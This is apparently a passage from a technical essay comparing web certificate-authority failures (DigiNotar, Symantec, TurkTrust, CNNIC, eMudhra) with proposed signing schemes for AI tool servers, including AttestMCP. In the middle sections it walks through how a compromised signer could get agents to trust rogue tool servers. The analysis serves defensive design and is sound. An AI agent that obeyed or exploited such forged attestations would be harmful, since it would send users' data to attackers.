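Luck therefore played a large part in the discovery, because the attacker had picked a target that also made a browser. Most other sites had no comparable protection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found requests in the status service's records about eight more serial numbers that matched no known certificate. These may have been tests or smaller attacks, and nobody has established which. Public certificate logs, a later response to this kind of fraud, are meant to give every site owner a chance to notice it.

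### Why browsers removed the whole authority

Revoking the forged Google certificate dealt with only one forgery. DigiNotar could not supply a complete list of the others, and the intruder might have backdated some to before the break-in. Browsers could not tell these from genuine certificates. RFC 5280 also calls for revoking every certificate that other authorities have issued to a compromised authority, which cuts its customers off from those of other authorities. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those issued to customers who had done nothing wrong.

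It made one exception, for a certificate authority that served shop payment terminals. The intruder had taken over that authority's server like the others, but DigiNotar said the smartcard that activated its key had been in a vault the whole time.

Deleting DigiNotar's root certificate from the browser was not enough to remove DigiNotar. Authorities sometimes sign one another's keys, and this cross-signing gives a certificate a second chain leading to a different root. In an advisory of 6 September, Mozilla (2011) explained that DigiNotar's certificates could still have passed as valid this way after the first fix. The new version of Firefox therefore explicitly rejected DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates.

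Much of the harm fell on the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for vehicle and property registration and for citizens' logins to public services. These certificates chained to the state's own root certificate, and the government's computer emergency team at first believed they were safe. According to a Mozilla statement reproduced on Launchpad, a site for software developers, the government asked Mozilla to exempt them, and Mozilla agreed. The government changed its mind after an audit. Computerwoche, a German computer magazine, reported that the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told citizens not to log in to government sites until new certificates were in place.

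Fox-IT never found a rogue government certificate, but it did find two serial numbers it could not explain on the relevant server, along with the eight-hour gap in the log. That was enough to cast doubt on the government certificates, because DigiNotar had no independent record that could rule out forgery. The company went bankrupt on 20 September. Its last government certificates remained unrevoked until 28 September, and some that the tax administration used outlasted the general revocation in November, with extra safeguards. Replacing certificates that a country relies on takes time, which gives an authority's customers a reason to argue for continuing to trust it.

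### What the tool-server designs assume about their signers

Signed capability claims also rely on signers, which an intruder could take over in the same way. Maloyan and Namiot list a compromised authority among the problems that AttestMCP does not solve. They call the risk "mitigated by federation, but not eliminated", since several makers of host applications would each run an authority. Metere assumes that the attacker does not have any trusted signer's private key, and that the host and its local list of trusted keys are secure.

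*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a separate work from the login study by Zhou and colleagues, takes a similar position. It proposes giving each AI agent a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's full tool list. If the tools change, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access. The certificates form a tree with authorities, people and organisations at the top and agents below. The attacker in Zhou's model can control the network and take over some agents, but cannot compromise anything that is not an agent. Zhou acknowledges that the design inherits the risks of ordinary certificate authorities, and points to the usual remedies, such as giving certificates short lifetimes and requiring several parties to approve each one.

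Every design has to make some assumption of this kind, because a signature cannot protect anyone from whoever controls the key. The designs differ in how much protection would be lost if the assumption failed. For the company mail server at mail.example from the previous section, suppose an intruder can make the relevant signer sign anything and can then delete the records.

Under AttestMCP, the intruder could issue a certificate in the mail server's name with any list of features. Hosts that trust the breached authority would accept it, and so would other vendors' hosts, because the authorities would cross-sign. Maloyan and Namiot give no rule for which servers each authority may certify. Federation would keep the other authorities running after a break-in at one, but it would not confine the false certificates to one vendor's users. The web already had many independent authorities in 2011,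 and Google was exposed through one it did not use. AttestMCP's request labels and consent prompts would still work.

Zhou's central check would also do little to stop an intruder at the root. The intruder could certify an agent with harmful tools and put the hash of those tools in the certificate, so the hashes would match. If the intruder had instead taken over an organisation further down the tree, the limits in that organisation's certificate would still apply, including a cap on the sensitivity of the credentials its agents may use.

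The admission design would keep more of its protection. With the security team's key, the intruder could forge a document that cleared any server at any address for internal data, and it would pass all eight checks. The forgery could not clear a server for confidential data, because the host does not accept that key for that level. It also could not change the host's own register of permitted servers and their tools, so a rogue server at a new address would receive no calls until someone at the company registered it. That person might well register it, though, because their own security team would appear to have approved it.

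The admission design can also be attacked without breaking into the security team, because its check on the server's address depends on the web's certificates. A break-in like DigiNotar's could give an attacker a rogue web certificate for mail.example. If the attacker could also divert the company's traffic, they could present the genuine signed document unaltered. The host would accept the address as correct and send its searches, along with any access token, to the attacker. A host that accepted only the company's own certificates for the connection would avoid this.

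Metere's practice of signing offline is a real defence. The payment authority, which kept its smartcard in a vault, was the only one whose certificates Fox-IT did not condemn, and a disconnected key would be protected in the same way. A security team that approves a few servers a month can sign offline. AttestMCP's authorities would find this harder, because they would have to serve thousands of publishers and would probably need keys that are always available.

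### Who would notice, and who would act

Chrome caught the forged Google certificate because it had a stored list of the keys to expect. AttestMCP's pinning only warns when a credential is missing. A forged certificate from a trusted authority is a valid credential, so it would cause no warning. The admission design's register is closer to Chrome's check because it holds facts about the server that did not come from the signer. However, it lists the server's address and tools but not its key.

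The last of Zhou's published verification steps is to refuse any certificate that the issuer has revoked. None of the steps checks whether the issuer has a record of the certificate. If the records used in the last step were incomplete, as DigiNotar's were, a rogue certificate missing from them would pass.

Two of the designs would make the later investigation easier. Metere's hosts log which signing key they relied on to admit each server, and Zhou's record of interactions includes a hash of each agent's certificate. These records are not stored on the signer's servers, so an intruder there could not quietly edit them. A company could use them to find the servers or agents it had dealt with because of a bad signature. They would not reveal forgeries that nobody had yet presented to that company.

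Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate about a day after it became public, but by then the certificate was 50 days old, so a four-hour limit would have shortened only the last day. The limit also applies only to certificates that somebody can identify. For the rest, hosts would have to reject the authority itself, and because of cross-signing they would need an explicit block like the one Mozilla added to Firefox.

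Metere leaves a way of revoking compromised signing keys to future work. Until then, an operator has to take a compromised key off the list by hand, unless it expires first. The strict version of Enclawed locks the list, so removing a key requires a restart. This is a small job for a company that runs its own signer, and no other company's hosts are affected. But if an outside signer vouched for servers to hundreds of companies, each company would have to hear about a break-in and remove the key itself, whereas Mozilla could protect Firefox users with one update.

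## Who should be allowed to sign, and who removes a bad signer?

A browser accepts certificates from many authorities, and by default each of them can vouch for any website. An attacker can therefore impersonate a bank with a certificate from an authority the bank has never dealt with, however carefully the bank chose its own. The break-in at DigiNotar exposed Google's users in this way. The weakness came up again in October 2026, when a researcher found that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate authorities at eMudhra, an Indian company. According to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*, six of those keys could be used to make a certificate that looked valid for any site.

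### How small risks add up

Some invented figures show why the number of authorities matters. Suppose browsers accept 100 authorities, and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails that year is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The chance of at least one serious failure is therefore about 39% a year, even though the bank's own authority has only a 0.5% chance of failing. Halving every authority's failure rate would reduce that 39% only to about 22%.

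Real authorities are not equally careful, which makes the risk easier to reduce. Suppose 90 of the 100 each have a 0.1% chance of failure and the other ten each have a 4.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance that at least one fails is still about 40%. Removing the ten weak authorities would cut that chance to about 9%, but someone has to be able to identify them and be willing to remove them.

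### Limits on what an authority can certify

Engineers have also tried to limit the damage that one authority can do. A *name constraint* is a field in an authority's certificate that lists the domains the authority may certify. If a university's authority is constrained to university.example, a browser will reject any certificate it signs for a bank. Name constraints suit an organisation that certifies only its own domains, but commercial authorities sell to customers everywhere, so they have no natural boundary. Browser makers can impose one themselves. In 2013, after an authority under the French state's root had signed certificates for Google's domains, Google changed Chrome to accept that root only for the domains of France and its overseas territories.

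*Certification Authority Authorization* (CAA) lets a domain's owner add a DNS record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Since September 2017, industry rules have required every public authority to check for this record before signing. Browsers do not repeat the check. CAA therefore helps when a fraudster sends a request to an honest authority, but not when an intruder controls an authority's signing servers, as at DigiNotar, because the intruder can skip the check.

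*Key pinning* moves the check to the browser. Chrome's built-in list of keys for Google's sites exposed the DigiNotar fraud, and a 2015 standard offered similar protection to every site. A site could send the browser fingerprints of its keys, and the browser would refuse any other key for that site for a period the site chose. After a user's first visit, this protection worked during that period even if a certificate authority failed.

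Browser makers gave up key pinning because mistakes did too much harm. A site that lost its pinned keys could lock out its regular visitors for months. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could pin the wrong keys, and visitors would stay locked out even after the owner recovered it. Few sites took the risk. Chrome dropped the feature in 2019 and Firefox in 2020, and both now rely more on public logs, which can expose a forged certificate without blocking a genuine site. AttestMCP's milder form of pinning does not tie a server to particular keys, so the server could change its keys without locking anyone out.

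### How browser makers discipline authorities

Removing a careless authority, which none of these limits does, is the job of the root programmes that Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run for their own software. Each programme maintains a root store, which Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as the list software uses to determine which certificates to trust.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority in Chrome's store to bring users more benefit than risk, and leaves that judgement to Google's "sole discretion". An authority must pass a full audit every year, with no gaps between audits. It must publish a report on every incident, however minor it seems, and answer Google's questions within 14 days. If the business is for sale, it must normally tell Google at least 30 days ahead, and the buyer cannot assume that Chrome will keep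 accepting the authority's certificates.

Google can act against a certificate authority by blocking particular keys within hours or deleting a root certificate from Chrome's store. It can also set a date after which Chrome accepts no new certificates under a root, while older ones work until they expire. An authority could backdate certificates to get around this cutoff, so Chrome uses the earliest timestamp from a public log instead of the date the authority wrote.

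### Symantec, Entrust and later removals

Symantec, which owned brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, was one of the largest certificate authorities when Google began to remove it. In January 2017 a message on a public mailing list drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) explained that several were for domains whose owners had not asked for them. The investigation then found a larger problem. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was poor.

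The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. Google estimated in March 2017 that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates, and Symantec strongly objected to Google's response (CircleID, 2017). By the end of July, after a long public debate, Google had decided that Chrome would reject Symantec certificates in two stages. Those issued before June 2016 would be rejected in April 2018, and nearly all the rest in October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival authority, instead of rebuilding it.

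Site owners had to replace certificates that had not expired. Those who renewed through Symantec's old systems in the autumn of 2017 had to replace the new certificate too, before October 2018. In April 2018, as the first stage of the distrust took effect, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was still warning owners that their sites would stop working if they did nothing.

Entrust's removal was quicker and much less disruptive for its customers. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not allege a break-in or a stolen key. From 12 November, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but kept accepting existing ones until they expired. Site owners could delay switching to another authority by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline.

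A year later, Google treated two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, the same way. In its 2025 announcement, also titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google gave similar reasons but only two months' notice.

The eMudhra case was more urgent because it involved weak keys. The Chrome Root Program explained in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had generated eight key pairs with almost no randomness. Chrome blocked the affected website keys at once and then removed one of eMudhra's two roots. eMudhra said it would leave the global market for website certificates, but it did not convince Google that its other keys were sound. Chrome therefore stopped accepting new certificates under the second root after 16 November 2026.

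| | Symantec | Entrust | Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Improper certificates and poor oversight of other issuers | Six years of compliance failures | Repeated compliance failures | Private keys that anyone could work out |
| Notice | About 15 months from the agreed plan to full removal | Four and a half months | Two months | None for the weak keys, under a month for the second root |
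| Existing certificates | Owners had to replace nearly all of them | Valid until expiry | Valid until expiry | Blocked under the weak keys, valid until expiry under the second root |

Google treated the two companies differently because it could trust Entrust's old certificates more than eMudhra's. Entrust had been careless about rules, but most of its certificates named the right owners, so letting them expire did little harm. With eMudhra, an attacker with a recovered key could have made a certificate at any time, so waiting for expiry would have left users exposed.

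### Why a large authority is harder to remove

Every removal of a certificate authority breaks some websites unless their owners replace their certificates in time. Users who see a warning page on a site they need may blame the browser and switch to another. This risk is bearable when the authority is small. *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports eMudhra's first estimate that about 30,000 certificates would have to move to another authority. Google believed Symantec had issued at least that many certificates improperly, in addition to those it had issued properly.

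A large authority knows this too, so the threat of removal worries it less. Symantec was eventually removed, but Chrome kept its roots for more than a year after Google publicly lost confidence in them.

Connections between authorities make removal harder. Sectigo, another authority, had cross-signed the six eMudhra intermediates that issued website certificates, so each also had a chain to a Sectigo root. Browsers could block the individual certificates, but some command-line tools on Apple's computers had no such block. Apple told administrators that they could remove the Sectigo root by hand if they did not want to wait for an update. Doing so could make the tools reject other sites with sound certificates.

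Removing a bad authority has become easier since Symantec's time, partly because browsers can now set a cut-off date for new certificates. Automation should also make it easier for website owners to switch authorities. From March 2027, Chrome's policy requires authorities to offer automatic issue and renewal for every type of website certificate they sell. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, reported that Mozilla's new root policy pressed authorities to revoke certificates on time and to prepare for revoking very large numbers at once.

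### Four ways to choose signers for tool servers

Tool servers have no established set of signers yet, so their designers can still choose a different arrangement. Maloyan and Namiot compare a central authority, a federation and a web of trust. Metere takes a fourth approach, in which each organisation picks its own signers.

A single central authority would be the simplest option. Publishers would apply once, and hosts would need only one trusted key and one list of withdrawn certificates. It would also have the lowest chance of failure in the arithmetic above, since if one authority has a 0.5% yearly chance of failing, so does the whole system. But its failure would affect every host at once, and publishers would have nowhere else to go. Google could remove Symantec because site owners could buy certificates from other authorities. Removing a sole authority would halt the whole system,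 so that authority would have the least reason to fear being removed for bad behaviour.

AttestMCP proposes a federation of the vendors that make host applications, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains. The best argument for this is that these vendors have security staff and can update their own hosts directly, and that a publisher certified by one vendor could reach the users of all of them. With five vendors and the same invented failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 2.5%, far below 39%.

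But each vendor could still vouch for any server, so the web's structural weakness would return on a smaller scale. The number of vendors would also tend to grow, because new host makers would want to join. Cross-signing also needs firm rules. Chrome's policy requires an authority to give three weeks' notice and get Google's approval before it cross-signs a company outside Chrome's store. Maloyan and Namiot mention cross-signing agreements between vendors but do not explain who could join or how the others could end an agreement.

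A web of trust has no authorities. The best-known example is PGP, an encryption program from 1991, whose users sign the keys of people they have identified. The software accepts a stranger's key if enough people whom the user trusts have signed it. GnuPG, a free version, requires one fully trusted signer or three partly trusted ones by default. A web of trust for tool servers would let experienced developers vouch for one another's work, and no company could shut out a small publisher. A careless signer would mislead only the people who relied on that signer.

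Maloyan and Namiot identify complexity for users as the drawback, and PGP's history supports them. PGP users had to decide how far to trust each signer, and few people outside technical circles ever did. Agents would make this harder, because an agent that finds a useful server halfway through a task cannot wait while its user looks into the reputations of unfamiliar signers.

In the admission design, each organisation's list of trusted keys also sets the highest level of data for which each key can clear a server. In the sample list that comes with Enclawed, the community-signer key and the bundled-extension key can clear servers only up to internal data, while a third key can clear them up to restricted-plus.

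This arrangement deals with the any-authority problem most directly. If 100 organisations each have one signer with a 0.5% chance of failing each year, there is a 39% chance that at least one signer fails that year. But each organisation depends only on its own signer, so its own risk is 0.5%. An ordinary company might well guard its key less carefully than a professional authority does, so its real risk could be higher. The ceiling also partly serves the purpose of a name constraint, and it is easier to set. There is no natural way to limit a commercial signer by name, but a hospital can easily decide that an outside signer should never clear a server for patient records.

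The weakness is the amount of work this takes. A company with a security team can examine twenty servers and sign for them, but someone using an agent at home would have to accept somebody else's keys. Metere's specification allows for this, and lists X.509 chains among the possible sources of trusted keys. The web also allows both arrangements. Chrome comes with a public root store, and a company can add its own authority for internal sites, which Chrome's root policy does not govern. For organisations able to run a signer, their own keys with ceilings look like the best choice. Everyone else is harder to provide for, but a small federation is probably the most workable of the other three options, if somebody outside it can discipline its members.

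### Who would remove a bad signer?

On the web, the companies that make the software that checks certificates also control the list of accepted authorities. The makers of host applications are in the same position for tool servers, but under AttestMCP they would also be the authorities. If one vendor found that another was certifying servers carelessly, it would have to act against a company that also certified servers for its own users and could retaliate.

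A second conflict of interest arises when a vendor certifies its rivals' servers. If a company makes a popular host and also sells a calendar server, it could delay a competitor's application to certify a rival calendar server, or demand more evidence than it asks of its own developers. It might also have a sound security reason to refuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a refusal was justified. Federation gives the competitor another vendor to apply to, but this helps only if the first company's host must accept the second vendor's signature. A strict duty to accept it would also prevent the company from blocking a dangerous server.

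Google has a similar conflict on the web, because it decides which authorities Chrome accepts and also runs one, Google Trust Services. Some evidence suggests that it applies its rules to itself. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome intends to stop accepting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. According to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026), Google Trust Services now advises customers against using chains under one of its own roots and recommends another.

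One such case does not prove that Google is impartial, but the web has safeguards besides Google's good intentions. A forum of authorities and browser makers writes the industry's common rules, the Baseline Requirements, and no single company can grant exemptions from them. Authorities must report their mistakes publicly, so anyone can compare how Google treated similar cases. Three other large root programmes make their own decisions. AttestMCP's published description has no equivalent of the audits, public incident reports or independent programmes.

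Existing web certificate authorities could also sign capability claims, since they already have auditors and experience guarding keys. But Chrome now reserves its root store for website certificates, so an authority would probably need separate root keys to sign capability claims, and Chrome's programme would not supervise those keys.

Whoever removes a bad signer also has to reach the software that relies on that signer. The anonymous site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that Chrome and Firefox blocked the weak keys on 17 October, the day of the researcher's report, Apple's devices did so on the 19th, and Microsoft's platforms on the 20th. Many other programs ignore revocation data and needed a software update. On Apple's computers, these included the curl and git tools and the copy of Python that comes with the system. Developers often write AI hosts and tool servers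 in Python, so some of them may have kept accepting the weak keys after browsers stopped. A federation of host makers could update its own products quickly, but it couldn't do the same for hosts that other people had built.

### Replacing old keys

Even a well-run signer eventually has to replace its keys. The longer a key is in use, the more chances someone has to steal it, and the more likely its algorithm is to be outdated. Root keys are the hardest to replace because copies of the root certificate are built into software all over the world.

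Chrome now removes a root certificate once its key is 15 years old, with a transitional timetable for the oldest ones. Roots with keys from 2006 and 2007 were due for removal in April 2026, and those with keys from 2012 to early 2014 are due for removal in April 2029. Google also advises certificate authorities to apply for a replacement within five years after a root is added to the store.

The change relies on cross-signing. Before applying, the authority uses its old root key to sign a certificate for the new one. A browser that doesn't recognize the new root can then follow the chain back to the old one, which it already accepts. Once Chrome has added the new root, the authority has 90 days to switch all new certificates to it. Chrome deletes the old root when the last certificate issued before that deadline has expired or been revoked.

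Older devices make this slower. DigiCert warns that some older operating systems may not include its newest roots, and suggests that customers install a cross-signed certificate. Rules can also change during the move. DigiCert had to revoke one of these cross-signed certificates in May 2026 because it lacked a field that Chrome requires. Root retirements of this kind are routine and do not imply misconduct. DigiCert told its customers that Chrome would remove three more DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026 because they had served purposes besides websites.

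An old root also needs removing when its owner stops using it for the web. Sleevi announced in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (December 2015) that Google would stop accepting an old Symantec root. Symantec had told Google that it would no longer follow the industry's rules for that root. If the root had stayed in Chrome, Symantec could have used it to sign for any website without following those rules.

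The tool-server designs cover key replacement in less detail. Metere's design provides no way to use an old key to authorize a new one, so an operator has to add the new key to each host. Maloyan and Namiot set no lifetime for the authorities' own keys.

### Replacing a weak algorithm

A weak algorithm is a more serious problem than a weak key, because if someone breaks a signature algorithm, every signer that uses it fails at once, however carefully each has guarded its keys. Adding more signers to a federation does not help. The 39% in the earlier example was based on the assumption that authorities fail independently, which does not hold in this case.

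The web used to respond slowly to weaknesses, as it did with SHA-1, once the standard hash function for certificates. A signature covers only a document's fingerprint. If an attacker can prepare two documents with the same fingerprint and get an authority to sign the harmless one, the signature will fit the harmful one too. In 2005, researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang showed that finding such pairs for SHA-1 would take much less work than its designers had intended. A stronger family of hash functions already existed, but many old phones, computers and payment terminals could not use it. Public authorities kept issuing SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, and Chrome accepted them until January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

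The web therefore took almost twelve years to respond to a published warning, and finished only weeks before the first public demonstration. The deadline for P-256 is much shorter, just over three months from the announcement. Visitors to a site that misses it will see a full-page warning (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*). The rule applies to the keys of authorities, including intermediates, but Google encourages site owners to move their own keys away from P-256 too. It presents the change as part of a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Chrome also plans to support a new post-quantum certificate format, Merkle Tree Certificates, early in 2027.

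Two days after Google's announcement, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch would not remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

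The statement does not name an algorithm, so the weaknesses could affect RSA, the Ed25519 signatures in the admission design, or no signature scheme at all. Google's announcement about P-256 does not mention the findings, and the close dates are not evidence of a connection. A signing scheme designed in late 2026 should make it possible to change the algorithm at short notice.

AttestMCP's description does not specify a signature algorithm for certificates. Its example certificate lasts a year, so all servers would have new signatures within a year of a change, if hosts could check them. Metere allows another algorithm in place of Ed25519 if signer and host agree on it, but the document has room for only one signature, so a server could not use the same document for both old and updated hosts during a changeover. A company that controls both the signer and the hosts could switch them together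 over a weekend, but a public server with thousands of unrelated users would have to choose which of them to cut off.

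## How far should the power to vouch be passed on?

When a browser maker accepts a certificate authority's root key, its browser usually also trusts any intermediate authority that the root certifies. The intermediate could be another department of the same company or a separate business abroad. Tool servers would raise the same problem if one signer let another sign on its behalf. AI agents also raise it when they hand part of a task, with the access it needs, to other agents.

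### Why authorities use intermediates

An intermediate lets an authority keep its root key offline and also makes a theft easier to recover from. If someone steals the key used for daily signing, the authority can revoke that intermediate and create another without replacing the root in all the software that contains it. Authorities have also used intermediates to share out the work. Benham (2002), in *IE SSL Vulnerability*, mentions that delegating signing to more local authorities can be convenient, as they may find it easier to check a local applicant's papers.

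The CA flag and the path length limit in the intermediate's certificate control this delegation. The limit is an optional number, stored next to the flag, that caps how many more intermediates may come below this one. Microsoft's *Basic constraints* explains that an authority may want a say in whether the authorities it certifies can certify others.

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), better known as RFC 5280, defines the limit as the largest number of intermediates that may follow the certificate in a valid chain. The last certificate, normally a website's, does not count, so an authority with a limit of zero can still sign certificates for websites. If the field is missing, there is no limit.

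Suppose a root signs a certificate for authority A with a limit of 1, and A signs one for authority B with a limit of 0. B then signs a certificate for shop.example, so the chain is root, A, B, shop.example. The chain is valid because one intermediate follows A and none follows B, which is within both limits.

If B certifies a third authority, C, and C signs for shop.example, then two intermediates follow A and one follows B. The chain breaks both limits, so the browser rejects it. B can still create the certificate for C, because anyone with a key can sign any file, so the limits take effect only because the browser counts the intermediates.

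The browser does this with a single running number. After A the number is 1, and B reduces it to 0, which leaves nothing for C. Even if A had forgotten to put a limit in B's certificate, the number would still have reached 0 at B. So an authority can't escape a limit set above it by leaving limits out of the certificates it signs.

An authority sometimes issues a certificate to itself, naming itself as both issuer and subject, to move from an old key to a new one. Such a certificate doesn't use up any of the allowance, but a limit inside it still applies to the certificates that follow. Even experienced programmers got part of this rule wrong. Google's TLS library ignored that limit until BoringSSL's *Fix handling of pathLenConstraint on self-issued intermediates* corrected the bug.

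### The browser that did not check

In August 2002 Benham reported that Microsoft's Internet Explorer did not properly check the CA flag. So the owner of any website with an ordinary certificate could act as a certificate authority and sign certificates for any other site, and the browser would accept them without a warning.

Internet Explorer 5 and 5.5 had no protection. Version 6 rejected a chain in which an ordinary certificate had signed another only if the ordinary certificate explicitly set the signing flag to false and marked the field containing it as critical, meaning that software must not ignore it. Thawte's certificates tended to do this, but VeriSign's usually left the field out, and Internet Explorer 6 then accepted the chain. Netscape 4 and Mozilla's browser did not have the flaw. RFC 5280 has a safer default: a certificate in the current format that lacks the flag gives no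 power to sign others.

The security bulletin from Microsoft (2002) the following month showed that the problem went beyond the browser. The fault was in certificate code that many Windows programs shared, so it also affected signed email and some logins. Several of Microsoft's Macintosh products had the same flaw, although they used separate code. The shared Windows code skipped the whole field, including the path length limit, so the attack worked even if the authorities had made no mistakes, and a limit of zero in every authority's certificate would not have stopped it.

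Microsoft stressed that the flaw was hard to exploit because an attacker also had to divert the victim's connection. Microsoft's *Information about Reported Web Security Vulnerability* added that users could always click on the lock icon and see the unusual issuer. Benham had already pointed out that by the time anyone looked, the browser would have sent the private data. Benham's argument was stronger, because few people inspect certificates, and an agent that connects to a tool server in the background may have no user watching.

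A certificate that Microsoft used to vouch for tested hardware drivers did not meet the stricter standard, so some customers who installed the patch could not install new hardware. Microsoft released a corrected patch in November. Checks added late tend to break things that worked only because the checks were missing, which is a reason for a new signing scheme to enforce its delegation rules from the first version.

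### Two intermediates in the wrong hands

On 24 December 2012, Chrome detected and blocked an unauthorized certificate for Google's domains. Google traced it to an intermediate certificate issued by TurkTrust, a Turkish certificate authority, and disclosed the case on 3 January in *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013). TurkTrust told Google that it had mistakenly issued two intermediate certificates in August 2011. SecurityWeek reported that the two organisations that received them should have got ordinary website certificates. Both organisations had been able to sign certificates for any website for 16 months.

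Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors* quotes Google engineer Adam Langley's explanation that intermediates "carry the full authority of the CA". On 25 December, Google blocked the intermediate that had signed the false certificate, and it later blocked the other one. FortiGuard's *Mis-issued TURKTRUST certificates* refers to evidence that a customer had used one of them to intercept traffic to domains it did not own. eWeek's *CA Leak Highlights Weakness in Net Security, Again* says that a machine, rather than a group of people, had gained the power to impersonate a site.

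The mistake was in issuing the two certificates, and whether a path length limit would have helped depends on which certificate contained it. A limit of zero in the mistaken certificates would still have let their holders sign for websites directly. But if TurkTrust had signed them with an intermediate that had a limit of zero, each would have counted as one intermediate too many, and browsers would have rejected anything signed with it. The two customers could still have used the certificates for their own sites, because the last certificate in a chain does not count toward the limit.

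A 2015 case looked similar but had a different cause. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which ran a certificate authority as well as China's national domain, deliberately gave an intermediate certificate to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. According to Google's public account that March, the two had agreed that MCS would sign only for domains it had registered. MCS instead installed the key in a proxy, a device that intercepts encrypted traffic by impersonating the destination site. The proxy produced certificates for several of Google's domains.

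CNNIC meant MCS to have an intermediate, and the proxy signed website certificates directly with it, so a depth limit would not have prevented this. The problem was the scope of the power CNNIC passed on. A name constraint would have let browsers enforce the limit that the two companies had only written into an agreement. Google announced in April that its products would stop accepting CNNIC's roots, with a temporary exemption for existing certificates, and Mozilla rejected new certificates from CNNIC.

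### Passing on a permission

All three cases involve the power to say who somebody is. Many signed claims about tool servers are instead about what somebody may do, which older research treated as a separate problem. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) was an experimental alternative to web-style certificates. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) observes that a program deciding whether to grant access needs to establish whether the holder of a key has permission, and almost never needs the spelling of a person's name.

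With certificates based on names, a program checking access has to combine two facts, such as "this key belongs to Alice" and "Alice may read this file". These often come from different issuers, and an attacker who subverts either issuer can get in. An SPKI certificate attaches the permission directly to the key. Investigators may still want Alice's name after an incident, but an error in the record of who holds the key would not let an intruder read the file.

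Permissions in this form are easy to pass down. Ellison et al. give the example of a firewall that protects American military computers and lists only the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates access to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until a soldier receives permission to use one protocol, without the right to pass it on. The firewall doesn't need a list of every soldier, and each person who delegates makes one decision about people they know.

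The designers disagreed about how to control the length of such chains, and considered three options:

- *No control.* Someone who may use a permission but may not delegate it can lend out the private key, or run a service that signs requests for other people. A ban would therefore fail, and might encourage people to share keys.
- *A yes-or-no flag.* Some issuers need to stop delegation at a definite point. The American Commerce Department might let a manufacturer declare its software fit for export, but would want a direct legal agreement with every manufacturer and so would not let one authorise another.
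- *A number.* An issuer could limit how far a permission spreads by setting a maximum depth.

SPKI's original design used a number to limit how many times a permission could be passed on, but the group settled on a yes-or-no flag because nobody could predict the right number. For instance, a person who creates a temporary key for a laptop needs one more level than planned. The group conceded that there was some logic in the argument against any control, which was that people could lend their keys anyway. But it assumed that most people would value their keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying.

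A depth limit also does little to control how widely a permission spreads, because it doesn't limit how many people receive it at each level. A single holder could pass a permission to 1,000 people with a depth of 1, while a permission with a depth of 3 reaches only 14 people (2 + 4 + 8) if everyone passes it to two others. The flag doesn't control width either, and a holder whose flag is set to yes can start a chain of any length. But setting the flag to no does stop the holder from passing the permission on.

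### A signed stand-in for one user

Proxy certificates put some of these ideas into the web's own certificate format. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) describe an engineer, Steve, who wants to move large files between a company's machines overnight. Steve's private key is on a smartcard, and a transfer service has to act for Steve while the laptop is off. Steve uses the card once to sign a short-lived certificate for a new key, and the service uses that key and certificate to act for Steve. The service can sign further proxy certificates for the machines it contacts.

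A proxy certificate is much weaker than an intermediate. Its CA flag must not be true, and it can sign only other proxy certificates. The holder's name is the signer's name with one part added, so every name below Steve's begins with Steve's. Someone who steals a proxy can misuse Steve's rights until the certificate expires but cannot impersonate anyone else. By contrast, the holders of the two intermediates that TurkTrust issued by mistake could have impersonated any site on the web.

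Steve can narrow the rights further with a policy. Suppose Steve may use files A and B, and signs a proxy with a policy that permits files A and C. A separate authority also grants the proxy file D. The proxy's rights are then

{D} ∪ ({A, B} ∩ {A, C}) = {A, D}.

The policy excludes B. It permits C, but Steve had no right to C, so the proxy has none either. The file server has to work this out, and if it cannot interpret the policy, it must refuse the request or ignore the whole chain. Steve can also skip the narrowing by using a standard setting that passes on all of the signer's rights.

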